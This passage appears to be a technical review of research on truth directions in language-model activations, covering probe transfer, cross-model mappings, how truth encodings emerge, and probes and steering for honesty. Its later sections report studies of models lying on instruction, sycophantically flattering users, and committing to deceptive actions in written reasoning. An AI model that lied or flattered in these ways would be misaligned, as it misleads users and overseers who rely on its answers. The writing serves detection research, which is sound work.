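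Irrelevant text also changed the scores. Replacing the premises with random characters moved the score 68% as far as the real premises did, and unrelated premises moved it 79% as far. These figures count movement in either direction, so they include random variation. Training the probe on items with premises reduced the figures to 51% and 61%.

Schouten and colleagues also shifted the premises' activations along the direction in Llama 2-13B. Shifting true premises towards "false" lowered the scores of conclusions that followed from them by up to about ten percentage points. The model therefore seems to use this direction, or something correlated with it, when it draws on earlier text. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that relevant context usually changes truth directions more than random context does, and that context generally widens the gap between true and false statements. It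 is therefore better to treat a probe's score as an estimate of truth given the preceding text than as a fixed property of the sentence.

### From one fact to counting five cities

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* varied the number of steps needed to check a statement while keeping the subject the same. The simplest statements say that a city is in a country. Harder ones add "not", join two such statements with "and", or give the number of listed cities that are in a country. A separate series uses equations with one, two or three operations.

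At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on single facts worked well on negated facts, pairs of facts and counts over two cities, but much worse on counts over five cities. Training on the two-city counts did not help. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city counts, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city counts themselves. The difficulty began with lists of three cities. Equations showed a similar pattern, as probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

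Transfer from arithmetic to geography was much better. A probe trained on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts. Equations and statements about geography share almost no words, so this is some of the best evidence that a direction can serve different subjects.

*Testing the Limits* infers from the score of 0.82 that the model can perform the five-city task, and concludes that the low transfer must be a failure of the direction. This inference is uncertain because the probe was trained on 1,400 labelled counting statements and may have learned a cue specific to them. The study didn't check whether the model itself could count the cities. If it can't, a general truth direction would have little to detect.

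The truth direction also depends on the instructions in the prompt. The study compared plain statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, the two sets of probes were almost at right angles, and probes from plain statements lost much of their accuracy at some layers when the question was added. Directions from differently worded questions were closely aligned. A likely reason for the difference between plain statements and questions is that the activation just before an answer contains the model's classification of the statement, as the patching experiments showed, while the activation at the end of a plain statement does not. Adding the question also improved transfer from one-operation equations to the same simple city statements, from 0.96 to about 1.

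### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that general and specific truth directions exist side by side. The researchers wrote or adapted statements for five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as a triangle having three sides
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as "99 < 100"
- fictional, such as Peter Pan being able to fly
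- ethical, such as whether an action is wrong.

The researchers added two datasets about lying. For the first, on sycophantic lying, they asked a model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a certain answer. They counted it as a lie when the model abandoned its first answer for the user's. In the matching honest case, the same user preferred the answer the model had already given. The second dataset put true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". They call these statements expectation-inverted and label the true ones as lies because those violate the instruction.

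One study trained logistic regression probes on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaging the activations over all the tokens in each response. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the others. For example, the probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. However, these probes scored only about 0.55 on both datasets about lying.

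The labels are reversed for the expectation-inverted statements, so a probe that still tracked factual truth would have scored close to 0. A score near 0.5 suggests that the instruction changed the activations enough for the probe to track neither truth nor obedience.

A probe trained on all ten datasets, including three earlier tests of deception, did about as well on each as the best single-dataset probe. The researchers conclude that a general direction exists even where probes fail to transfer between pairs of datasets. PCA would not have found this direction, because true and false statements overlapped along the components with the greatest variance.

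The researchers also compared the original pretrained models with versions further trained as assistants. Probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethical had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the assistant versions, this fell to 0.59 and 0.62, respectively. The researchers suggest that this drop may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic. The evidence is only correlational, and in two Qwen models the drop appeared only when they constrained the probes much more strongly.

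### When perpendicular probes agree

To explain which probes transfer, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses a cosine weighted by the covariance Σ of the test activations. For two probe directions a and b, it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, even those in which activations hardly vary. If probe a is (1, 10, 0), probe b is (1, 0, 10), and the test activations vary only along the first coordinate, both probes rank every statement in the same order. Their weighted cosine is 1, but their ordinary cosine is 0.01. This matters in practice because the activations in the study varied mainly along fewer than 200 of their 8,192 dimensions.

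Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The researchers leave the reason for this close fit to future work, but much of it follows from the formula. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between those scores. If b was trained on the test dataset and classifies it almost perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with b's must also classify it well.

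The weighted cosine therefore describes transfer more than it explains why it happens. But it undermines the argument from ordinary cosines, since Azizian et al. and Armstrong et al. could have found nearly perpendicular directions even if the tasks shared a representation of truth.

### Does poor transfer rule out a general direction?

The researchers are right that one direction doesn't serve all subjects and tasks. Suppose that in one domain, the average activations of true and false statements differ by 1 on the first coordinate and by 3 on the second. A difference-in-means probe trained there points along (1, 3). In another domain, the averages again differ by 1 on the first coordinate, but the second is unrelated to truth. If the coordinates have standard deviations of 0.2 and 1 in that domain, and both groups are normally distributed, the probe's AUROC is 0.59. Yet the first coordinate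 alone would separate true from false statements almost perfectly in both domains.

The success of a joint probe doesn't prove that the domains share a feature, however. Suppose there are k domains, each with its own truth direction uᵢ of length one, and all these directions are at right angles. True statements in domain i lie at uᵢ and false ones at −uᵢ. A probe trained on one domain is then at chance on all the others. But the sum

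w = u₁ + u₂ + ... + uₖ

gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1, whatever the domain. Some noise makes little difference. With ten domains and a standard deviation of 0.2 along each direction, the sum still has an AUROC of 0.99.

Azizian and colleagues found that the sum of seven separately trained probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets. They took this as confirmation that the directions were nearly orthogonal, because overlapping directions should interfere when added. But seven identical directions would add up to the same direction without interference, so the result shows only that a joint probe may be the sum of the separate ones.

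Fully separate directions can't be the whole explanation for the ten datasets, because transfer would then be at chance for every pair. The five kinds of truth transfer well to one another, so they must share something. It is unclear whether sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies share it too, or whether the joint probe just adds separate directions for them.

### What erasure and steering rule out

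The researchers tried to isolate general directions by training a joint probe, removing its direction from the activations, and training another on what was left. Repeating this gave them five directions, all at right angles to each other and all accurate across the ten datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test about insider trading.

This rules out the simplest version of the sum, in which each domain has only one truth direction. Removing w leaves a true statement in domain i at uᵢ − w/k. A second general direction v would need a positive score for all k of these points, but the scores add up to

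v · (u₁ + ... + uₖ − w) = 0

so they can't all be positive. If each domain has at least five truth directions of its own, though, five successive sums are possible. The next step of the experiment suggests that the domains do have several. After removing the directions shared by all or some of the datasets, the researchers found four more for each dataset, which were accurate on that dataset and mostly near chance on the rest.

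They also used LEACE, EleutherAI's method for erasing a label from activations, to remove one kind of truth at a time. New probes trained on each remaining dataset still classified it perfectly, so what had been erased wasn't necessary for classifying any of them. But some of these probes no longer transferred to other datasets that probes had classified well before the erasure. Erasing a direction that belonged to one domain alone should not affect transfer between two others, so this is good evidence that some directions are shared by three or more domains, though it doesn't show that any is shared by all ten.

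To test whether models use these directions, the researchers added them to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model 1,024 factual questions and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, domain-specific directions raised the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The general direction made both answers more probable, but the wrong one more so.

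The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a combination of domain-specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. This is close to the sum described above, so the steering results don't exclude it, but they don't establish it either. The effects are small, and a test of factual recall favors directions that come from factual statements. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one.

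A more direct test is to leave a domain out of the training data, since a sum of domain-specific directions cannot include one for a domain the probe wasn't trained on. The joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* was tested only on the kinds of data it was trained on. Liu and colleagues left out whole kinds of task and reached about 70% accuracy, while Azizian and colleagues left out one dataset at a time and found large drops in performance.

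## Which models have a truth direction and why one forms

The claim that truth directions are universal can mean three things. One is that every model has some direction that separates true from false statements. Another is that the same method, such as taking the difference in means at the full stop in a middle layer, finds that direction in every model. The third is that the directions of different models correspond, so that a mapping between two models' activations takes one model's direction to the other's. Evidence for one claim may not settle the others. If a method fails on a model, for example, the model may still have a truth direction.

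The last claim involves a mapping because researchers can't directly compare truth directions from different models. An activation has 5,120 coordinates in LLaMA-2-13B and 8,192 in the 70B version, so the cosine between their truth directions isn't defined. Equal lengths wouldn't make the comparison meaningful, because the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. If a model represents truth along (1, 0), a copy whose activations are rotated by 90 degrees represents it along (0, 1). The cosine is 0, although the two models always give the same outputs.

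### Three sizes of LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark ran PCA on the larger_than and smaller_than datasets together in three sizes of LLaMA-2. In the 7B model, the statements cluster by surface features, such as whether they contain the word "eighty". In the 13B model, the two datasets have opposite truth directions, and in the 70B model they share one.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published accuracy of difference-in-means probes with that of a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements. Both are trained on one dataset and tested on another.

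| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities + neg_cities | neg_sp_en_trans | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| larger_than | smaller_than | 0% | 7% | 55% |

For the negated Spanish translations, wording doesn't help and the probes are almost perfect. For the number comparisons, the wording-only classifier gets every answer wrong. It has probably learned a weight for each number in each position, which gives the right answer for "larger" and the wrong one for "smaller". The 13B probe does almost as badly. The 70B probe is only slightly better than chance. The PCA plot suggests that the 70B model has a direction common to both sets, but difference in means doesn't find it from larger_than alone.

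Transfer to other subjects improves more clearly with size. Marks and Tegmark found that difference in means did worse than logistic regression and CCS on the 7B model but about as well on the two larger models. In those two, every kind of probe trained on both number sets was more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. Some of the improvement may come from larger models knowing more of the words, since a probe has nothing to detect when the model doesn't know a word. With three models from one family, it is hard to separate the effect of size from anything else that changes with it.

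### Eight Llama models and the word "not"

Bao and colleagues tested the base and chat versions of four Llama models. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of the same statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Successful topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
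| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

In the more capable models, the choice among four kinds of probe made little difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models have consistent truth directions, and that the models, rather than the probes, caused earlier failures on negations. Capability fits the results better than size, since Llama-3.1-8B matches the larger but older Llama-2-13B.

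The test is less informative about whether a model has a truth direction at all. It counts an AUROC of 0.51 as a success and treats 0.08 as a failure equal to 0.5, even though 0.5 is chance and 0.08 means the ranking of true and false statements is almost completely reversed. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, which is about where *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found the general and polarity-sensitive directions equally strong in the instruct version, so small differences between topics could easily decide the result.

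Bao and colleagues used layers 12 and 13 of Llama-2-7B. At layer 16, Schouten and Bloem found a direction that separates true from false statements about cities, both affirmative and negated. So Llama-2-7B has a truth direction for at least one topic, and its zero in the table reflects the choice of layer and training data as well as the model.

Bao and colleagues also tested whether a probe could find a truth direction in an untrained network. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained probes on statements about animals. The probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the original weights. The direction therefore comes from the model's training.

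Their probes also transferred from simple statements to question answering. Llama-3.1-8B generated 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55.3% of them were right. Among the 80.3% of answers that a probe labelled true, 64.1% were right. These figures imply that the probe rejected about 35% of wrong answers and 7% of right ones, so it was a useful but weak filter.

### Fourteen small models

Vicidomini applied the same method to 14 models from six families, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The method takes the top singular direction of the differences between paired statements, again using activations at the full stop. The pairs came from CounterFact, the source of Marks and Tegmark's set of varied and often obscure facts. The direction's AUROC was above chance in every model, ranging from 0.616 in OLMo-2-1B to 0.876 in the instruct version of Gemma-2-2B. The best layer varied by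 model, from 36% to 63% of the way through.

A probe trained with labels did better than the top PCA direction in every model. Vicidomini treats the gap between the two as a measure of how many dimensions truth takes up, and reports that within each model family the gap is smaller for models that correctly completed more of 200 CounterFact prompts, the study's measure of knowledge.

| Models | Facts known | Gap in AUROC |
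|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B and 3B | 36%, 42% | 0.141, 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B | 28%, 32%, 38% | 0.057, 0.062, 0.051 |
| Granite, 1B and 3B | 26%, 34% | 0.144, 0.150 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruct and base | 34%, 36% | 0.007, 0.098 |

The pattern holds for the two Llama models and roughly for Qwen, but Granite and Gemma show the opposite. The interpretation is also doubtful, because a linear probe is itself a single direction. A gap shows only that the direction with the largest differences is not the one that best separates true from false statements. This can happen even when truth has one dimension, as in the earlier two-number example.

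Mixing different kinds of facts had a much clearer effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap was 0.062 on CounterFact alone but 0.203 on a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA. This suggests that the leading direction depends on the statements used.

Vicidomini also measured what attention and the MLP each add to the residual stream. At the best layer, attention's output separated true from false statements better than the MLP's output in all 14 models. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the AUROC was 0.895 for attention and 0.815 for the MLP. This makes sense at the full stop, because only attention can bring in information from earlier words.

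Truth becomes harder to read after the best layer, and the MLPs cause much of the decline. When Vicidomini set their outputs to zero in the next three layers of nine models, the AUROC at the end of those layers rose in every model, by 0.05 to 0.21. Zeroing attention instead usually lowered it. But the MLPs' outputs only slightly counteract the truth direction. Removing only the part along that direction raised the AUROC by an average of 0.014 per layer, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing. In three models, removing the part at right angles to the truth direction made truth harder to read in later layers, so those layers probably use some of what the MLPs add.

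With a truth direction fitted just before the best layer's MLP adds its output to the residual stream, that MLP pushed activations away from truth in most of the models tested, as the next layer's MLP did. The exceptions included a Granite model that routes each token through a few of many small MLPs. Vicidomini had earlier concluded that the best layer's MLP pushed activations towards truth, using a direction fitted after that MLP's output was already in the residual stream.

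Vicidomini is an independent researcher working alone, and other groups don't seem to have replicated these results. Vicidomini reports failed predictions and withdraws several earlier claims, which makes the study easier to judge. But most of the evidence comes from 250 pairs in one dataset. Vicidomini estimates a sampling error of about 0.022 for each AUROC, which is larger than several of the differences in the table above.

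### Carrying a direction from one model to another

Rotation doesn't change the angles between directions within a model, so these angles can be compared across models without a mapping. Vicidomini found a separate truth direction for each of 33 relations, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, and calculated the cosines between them. The pattern of cosines correlated positively in all 91 pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.80, counting only relations for which the directions worked in both models and correcting for noise.

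The correction divides the observed correlation by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ measure how well each model's pattern repeats with a new sample of facts. If r₁ is 0.9 and r₂ is 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.68 becomes 0.80.

OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama were trained without a larger model as a teacher, yet their patterns match those of other models about as well as the rest do, so shared training doesn't obviously explain the agreement. Shared vocabulary might explain part of it, because statements about mother tongues, spoken languages and official languages all end in the name of a language. The patterns hardly agreed in an early layer, which counts against this explanation, but attention may not yet have carried those names to the full stop at that layer.

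Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested a mapping directly. They used six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. To carry a probe from model A to model B, they took four steps:

1. Run both models on the same 600 neutral sentences and record one activation per sentence, 60% of the way through each model.
2. Centre the activations and find the rotation R that minimises the total of |Ra − b|², where a and b are the two models' activations for the same sentence. (If the models have different numbers of coordinates, R preserves lengths and angles only within a shared subspace.)
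3. Train a difference-in-means probe w on model A with labels, and rotate it to get Rw.
4. Use Rw to score model B's activations, without any labels from model B.

On TruthfulQA, the rotated probes had an AUROC of 0.82 across pairs of Qwen and Gemma models, compared with 0.87 for probes trained on model B itself. In pairs that included Llama 3.1 or OLMo 3, the rotated probes reached 0.81. So a rotation learned from unlabelled text can transfer much of what a truthfulness probe detects.

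However, the rotated direction differs considerably from the model's own direction. Their cosine similarity on TruthfulQA was about 0.37 after correcting for sampling noise and the limited range of the neutral sentences. Two quite different directions can both classify well, as with CCS and PCA.

More flexible mappings, including small neural networks, matched the neutral sentences more closely but transferred probes less well. Alpman and Altun explain that these mappings shrink directions along which neutral text varies little, and that some of the information about truthfulness lies in those directions.

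These results are only indirect evidence about truth directions. On TruthfulQA, the probes may detect a style of wrong answer that all six models represent. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) compares attention heads sensitive to whether an answer is faithful to its context. Rotating Vicuna-7B's probe weights towards Mistral-7B's made the two models' heads correspond better, but still not as well as heads in related models. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the rotation was fitted to the same weights. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that a rotation can transfer facts, such as a country's capital, between models trained separately on different languages, but this concerns the content of facts rather than a truth direction.

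There seem to be no published tests of such a mapping on curated true and false statements, or of truth directions in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Alpman and Altun turned this written reasoning off. A model that checks a claim in its written reasoning might evaluate it less fully at the full stop, so results from other models may not apply to reasoning models.

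### Why recording truth could help predict text

Models learn to predict text without being trained to label statements as true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* proposes that a truth direction forms because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that says the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

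The researchers tested this idea with artificial sequences such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo", which contain two subjects, each followed by an attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that ignores the first pair can only give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ. A model that uses the first pair to tell which kind of sequence it is reading can be confident in a true sequence and spread its probability over all attributes in a false one. With many possible attributes, this saves an average of

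H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when predicting the second attribute. The saving is 1 bit when ρ = 0.5 and only 0.08 bits when ρ = 0.99.

### How one layer can compare a fact with a memory

The simplest model in the study has one attention layer and no MLP. Let e(France) be the vector for France as an input, and u(Paris) the vector that makes Paris more likely as the next output. With every strength set to 1, the trained layer adds these vectors:

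on reading "France": −e(France) + u(Paris)

on reading "Paris": e(France) − u(Paris)

The two lines cancel. If "Tokyo" follows "France" instead, the second line becomes e(Japan) − u(Tokyo) and nothing cancels, so a false pair leaves a longer activation than a true one.

No linear probe can detect this difference yet. Any linear score here is the sum of a score for the subject and a score for the attribute. The scores of France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo therefore add up to the same total as those of France–Tokyo and Japan–Paris, so no threshold can have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below it.

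The model then normalizes each activation, rescaling them all to the same length. In this example, the activation at the attribute token has a squared length of 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one. One of its coordinates marks the token's position and is always 1 before normalization. Afterward, that coordinate is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true pairs and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones, so a linear probe can separate them. The same rescaling makes the model more confident in its next prediction after a true pair, when higher confidence is justified.

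A version of the model that also learned its input vectors and attention went through two phases in training. With 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, it memorised the facts within 1,000 batches and predicted the correct attribute even in false sequences. A truth direction appeared abruptly only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the model became less confident after false pairs. The direction took longer to appear when false sequences were rarer, and it never appeared when there were none. The hypothesis predicts this, because recording truth doesn't improve the model's predictions if every sequence is true.

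Small transformers with MLPs went through the same phases when the researchers trained them on ordinary sentences from CounterFact, paired so that both were true or both false. Each model learned only one relation, such as where people worked, so the experiment doesn't explain why a direction learned from number comparisons would also separate true and false statements about Spanish words.

The mechanism also doesn't fully explain how models represent truth. It compares a stated attribute with the one the model has memorised, such as the country a city is in. The polarity-sensitive direction may represent this kind of match. The artificial sequences contain no negations, so the model never has to combine the match with "not" to decide whether a statement is true. "True" here means the usual answer in the training data, so a misconception repeated often enough would count as true.

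### Checks in text and in pretrained models

The researchers tested whether false statements cluster by using news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. Two events from the same article were both labelled as certain not to have happened about twice as often as chance would predict (0.09% of pairs, compared with 0.044%). This is weak support for clustering, because the labels don't show whether the articles' own statements were false. For example, the sentence "The minister did not resign" can be true even though it describes an event that did not happen.

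The researchers then gave Llama-3-8B statements about the languages people speak. The probability of the correct answer to the next statement was about 4.5 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding a multiple of the difference-in-means direction at layer 11 tended to raise it again. The model's predictions therefore depend on whether the preceding text is true, as the hypothesis requires. However, the model could be imitating a pattern of wrong answers in the prompt, and neither result shows why the direction formed during training.

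The researchers studied that process in saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI. For each version, they measured how often the model completed a fact correctly and how well a linear probe classified the preceding statements as true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
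| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, both measures rise together for most of training, without the long delay seen in the small model. The researchers suggest that this is because training keeps introducing new facts, so Pythia is still memorising some while it learns to evaluate others. They found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where truth becomes readable gradually over many layers. Large models therefore probably compute truth differently from the one-layer model, even if they learn to do so for the same reason.

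## From false statements to dishonest outputs

A truth direction separates true from false sentences that a model reads, whereas dishonesty depends on whether the sentences a model outputs conflict with its own information. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) calls a model truthful if it avoids asserting false statements, and honest if it asserts what it thinks is true.

Researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs at all, so they need a practical test for honesty. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is under no pressure to lie. An output that contradicts this answer counts as a lie.

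### Four false outputs

| Case | Output | Conflicts with the model's usual answer? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | "The capital of Australia is Sydney", from a model that always gives this answer | No | No |
| Fiction | "Peter Pan flew out of the window", in a retelling of the story | Yes, if taken literally | No |
| Instructed lie | "Paris is in Egypt", after a request for wrong answers | Yes | Yes, by the definition above |
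| Flattery | "You're right, 7 × 8 is 54", to a user who insists on it | Yes | Yes |

A probe that perfectly tracked the model's representation of real-world truth would score the first output as true and the other three as false. It would flag both the story and the flattery, although only the flattery misleads anyone. Telling these cases apart requires information about the request and the listener as well as the truth of the sentence.

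In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on factual claims also worked on statements about fictional worlds, but they were close to chance on flattering answers.

### Misleading examples in the prompt

Burns and colleagues ran an early test of whether activations stay accurate when outputs get worse. They put questions with wrong answers before each test question, expecting the model to imitate the errors. Most of their models were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

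Burns and colleagues found that examples with correct answers affected UnifiedQA in much the same way, so the unusual format may have caused the drop in its output accuracy. The results therefore don't establish that the model still had the right answers and failed to output them. The accuracy of CCS also depends on which activations it uses. The figures above come from the encoder. With activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the output's did. Some activations can therefore stay informative while the output gets worse, but the experiment did not test active lying, as Burns and colleagues point out.

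### Shifting 48 attention heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to bring a model's answers closer to its internal information. They used the TruthfulQA benchmark and models based on LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Their method has four steps:

1. Join each question to one of its right or wrong answers, and record the output of every head at the last token. This gives 5,918 examples.
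2. Train a linear probe on each head and select the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time.
3. For each selected head, compute the difference-in-means direction and the standard deviation of the head's output along it.
4. While the model writes an answer, shift each selected head's output by 15 standard deviations along its direction, and repeat this at every new token.

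The intervention shifts fewer than 5% of the heads, but by a large amount. If the true and false groups are bell-shaped, an accuracy of 83.3% implies that their centres are about 1.4 standard deviations apart. A shift of 15 standard deviations is more than ten times that gap.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. The score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna, both versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

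The gains came with drawbacks, as stronger shifts made the model decline to comment more often. Vicuna's share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, which implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Both models also became worse at predicting ordinary web text.

Alpaca's accuracy at ranking a truthful answer above the false ones it was given rose much less, from 27.8% to 31.9%. The shift therefore seems to affect what the model writes more than how it compares answers. When Li and colleagues limited each method to 5% of the questions, LLaMA-7B scored 49.5% when prompted with solved examples, 43.5% with the shift, and 51.4% with both.

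The choice of direction mattered, as it did when Marks and Tegmark changed a model's verdicts on Spanish translations. In this comparison, LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without a shift, 31.2% when shifted along random directions, 34.8% along the probes' own directions and 42.3% along the difference in means, each at its best strength. With the settings from TruthfulQA, the shift also raised accuracy on three other benchmarks by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

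This is good evidence that the directions affect truthfulness, but weaker evidence that they affect honesty. Li and colleagues describe their aim as closing the gap between "knowing" and "telling", but TruthfulQA scores answers against the facts, so a model that became more cautious about popular misconceptions would score higher whether or not it had been contradicting its own information. The success of edits to the 48 heads doesn't show that those heads store truth either, since Wang and Veitch later found that trained edits at random heads could work just as well.

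### An honesty direction from PCA

Zou and colleagues used PCA to find a direction for honesty. They took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's data and ran each one through the model twice, once instructing it to be honest and once to be dishonest. They then subtracted one activation from the other, reversed the sign of every other difference, and ran PCA on the results.

Without the reversal, centring would subtract the difference that all the pairs share, just as it removes truth from contrast pairs when the right answer is always "Yes".

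The first component predicted which of the two instructions the model had received, with over 90% accuracy on new examples. Since every statement in its training set is true, the component captures what changes when the prompt asks for dishonesty, not the difference between true and false sentences.

It also responded in scenarios without such an instruction. In one, a student who needs a good grade claims to have received a B+ instead of a D−. A detector that added up dishonesty scores over the middle 20 layers gave higher scores in this scenario than in one where the student admitted the D−. But it also flagged hallucinations, which can be honest mistakes. It flagged phrases that merely discuss lying too, such as "say that I did better", so it may partly detect dishonesty as a topic.

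When Zou and colleagues added the direction to a model's activations, the model answered honestly in the examples they tried, even when the prompt told it to lie. When they subtracted the direction, the model answered a factual question dishonestly, placing the world's highest mountain in the United States. They also measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA with several methods.

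| Method | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-2-13B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| One fixed direction per layer | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| A new vector for each question | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuned adapters | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The fixed direction, the only method in the table that resembles a truth direction, gained 3.1 and 6.5 points. The most successful method runs each question with "Give a truthful answer" and with "Give an untruthful answer", then adds the difference between the activations. It takes more than three times the usual computation. Because this difference changes with the question, it can contain information about the particular answer, so the method's success isn't evidence for a single honesty direction. The adapters, which are small trained additions to the model's weights, add almost no computation but affect every prompt.

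Zou and colleagues also tested the method on flattery by having the user suggest an answer. They read truthfulness from the 7B model's activations on TruthfulQA. With the suggestion, accuracy at the last token fell from 53.9% to 37.9%. In the middle of the word "truthfulness", slightly earlier in the prompt, it fell only from 52.4% to 51.8%. The activations near the answer seem to reflect the user's suggestion, while some earlier ones still favour the right answer.

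### Copying 46 heads from an honest run

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, looked for the parts of a model that carry out an instruction to lie. They asked Llama-2-70B-chat whether easy statements were true or false. With the best prompts, it was right more than 95% of the time when told to be honest and often less than 5% of the time when told to lie. Accuracy this far below chance shows that the model had information about which statements were true, since it could not otherwise have avoided the right answers so reliably.

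Campbell and colleagues then ran the model on the same statement once with each prompt and copied activations from the honest run into the lying one. Copying the attention outputs of layers 19 to 23, out of 80 layers, raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Using 50 statements, they searched for the heads that mattered in these layers and found only 46, or 0.9% of all heads in the model. The table shows the results of copying these heads' outputs over the last 25 tokens.

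| Topic | Honest prompt | Lying prompt | Lying prompt, 46 heads copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% |

They had chosen the heads using scientific facts, so the other rows test whether the result carries over to new topics. It mostly does, though least well for inventions. With a different pair of prompts, copying the same heads restored 89% to 99% accuracy on every topic. Copying outputs from the lying run into the honest run made its answers mostly wrong in many cases. Copying at the last token alone had little effect, raising accuracy on scientific facts from 4.4% to 8.8%.

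The method's main limitation is that it needs an honest run of the same question. A user who has a prompt that produces honest answers could just read the answer from that run. The experiment is therefore more useful for locating the mechanism than for correcting a model that lies under every prompt. It is also unclear what information the heads carry. Campbell and colleagues suggest it could be the truth of the statement, an intention to lie, or only the tokens of the answer.

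*The Point of No Return* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that write out their reasoning. It locates the sentence where the model commits to a deceptive action, such as an adviser choosing the investment that pays the higher commission. It then averages activations over such sentences to get an honest-minus-deceptive direction for selected attention heads. Researchers can add this direction during generation without a matching honest run.

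### What flips under an instruction to lie

Campbell and colleagues also trained probes on individual attention heads with one prompt, honest or lying, and tested them with the other. In the early and middle layers, many probes transferred well, with up to 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, some were only 10% accurate, and the directions for the two prompts pointed opposite ways. This suggests that the model, when told to lie, first evaluates the statement and then reverses the result.

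Long and colleagues studied the same question in newer models. An instruction to answer deceptively reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on simple affirmative statements from 97% to 10%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 98% to 16%. Other models followed the instruction much less. Llama-3.1-70B still judged 60% of the statements correctly, and Mistral-7B judged 92% correctly.

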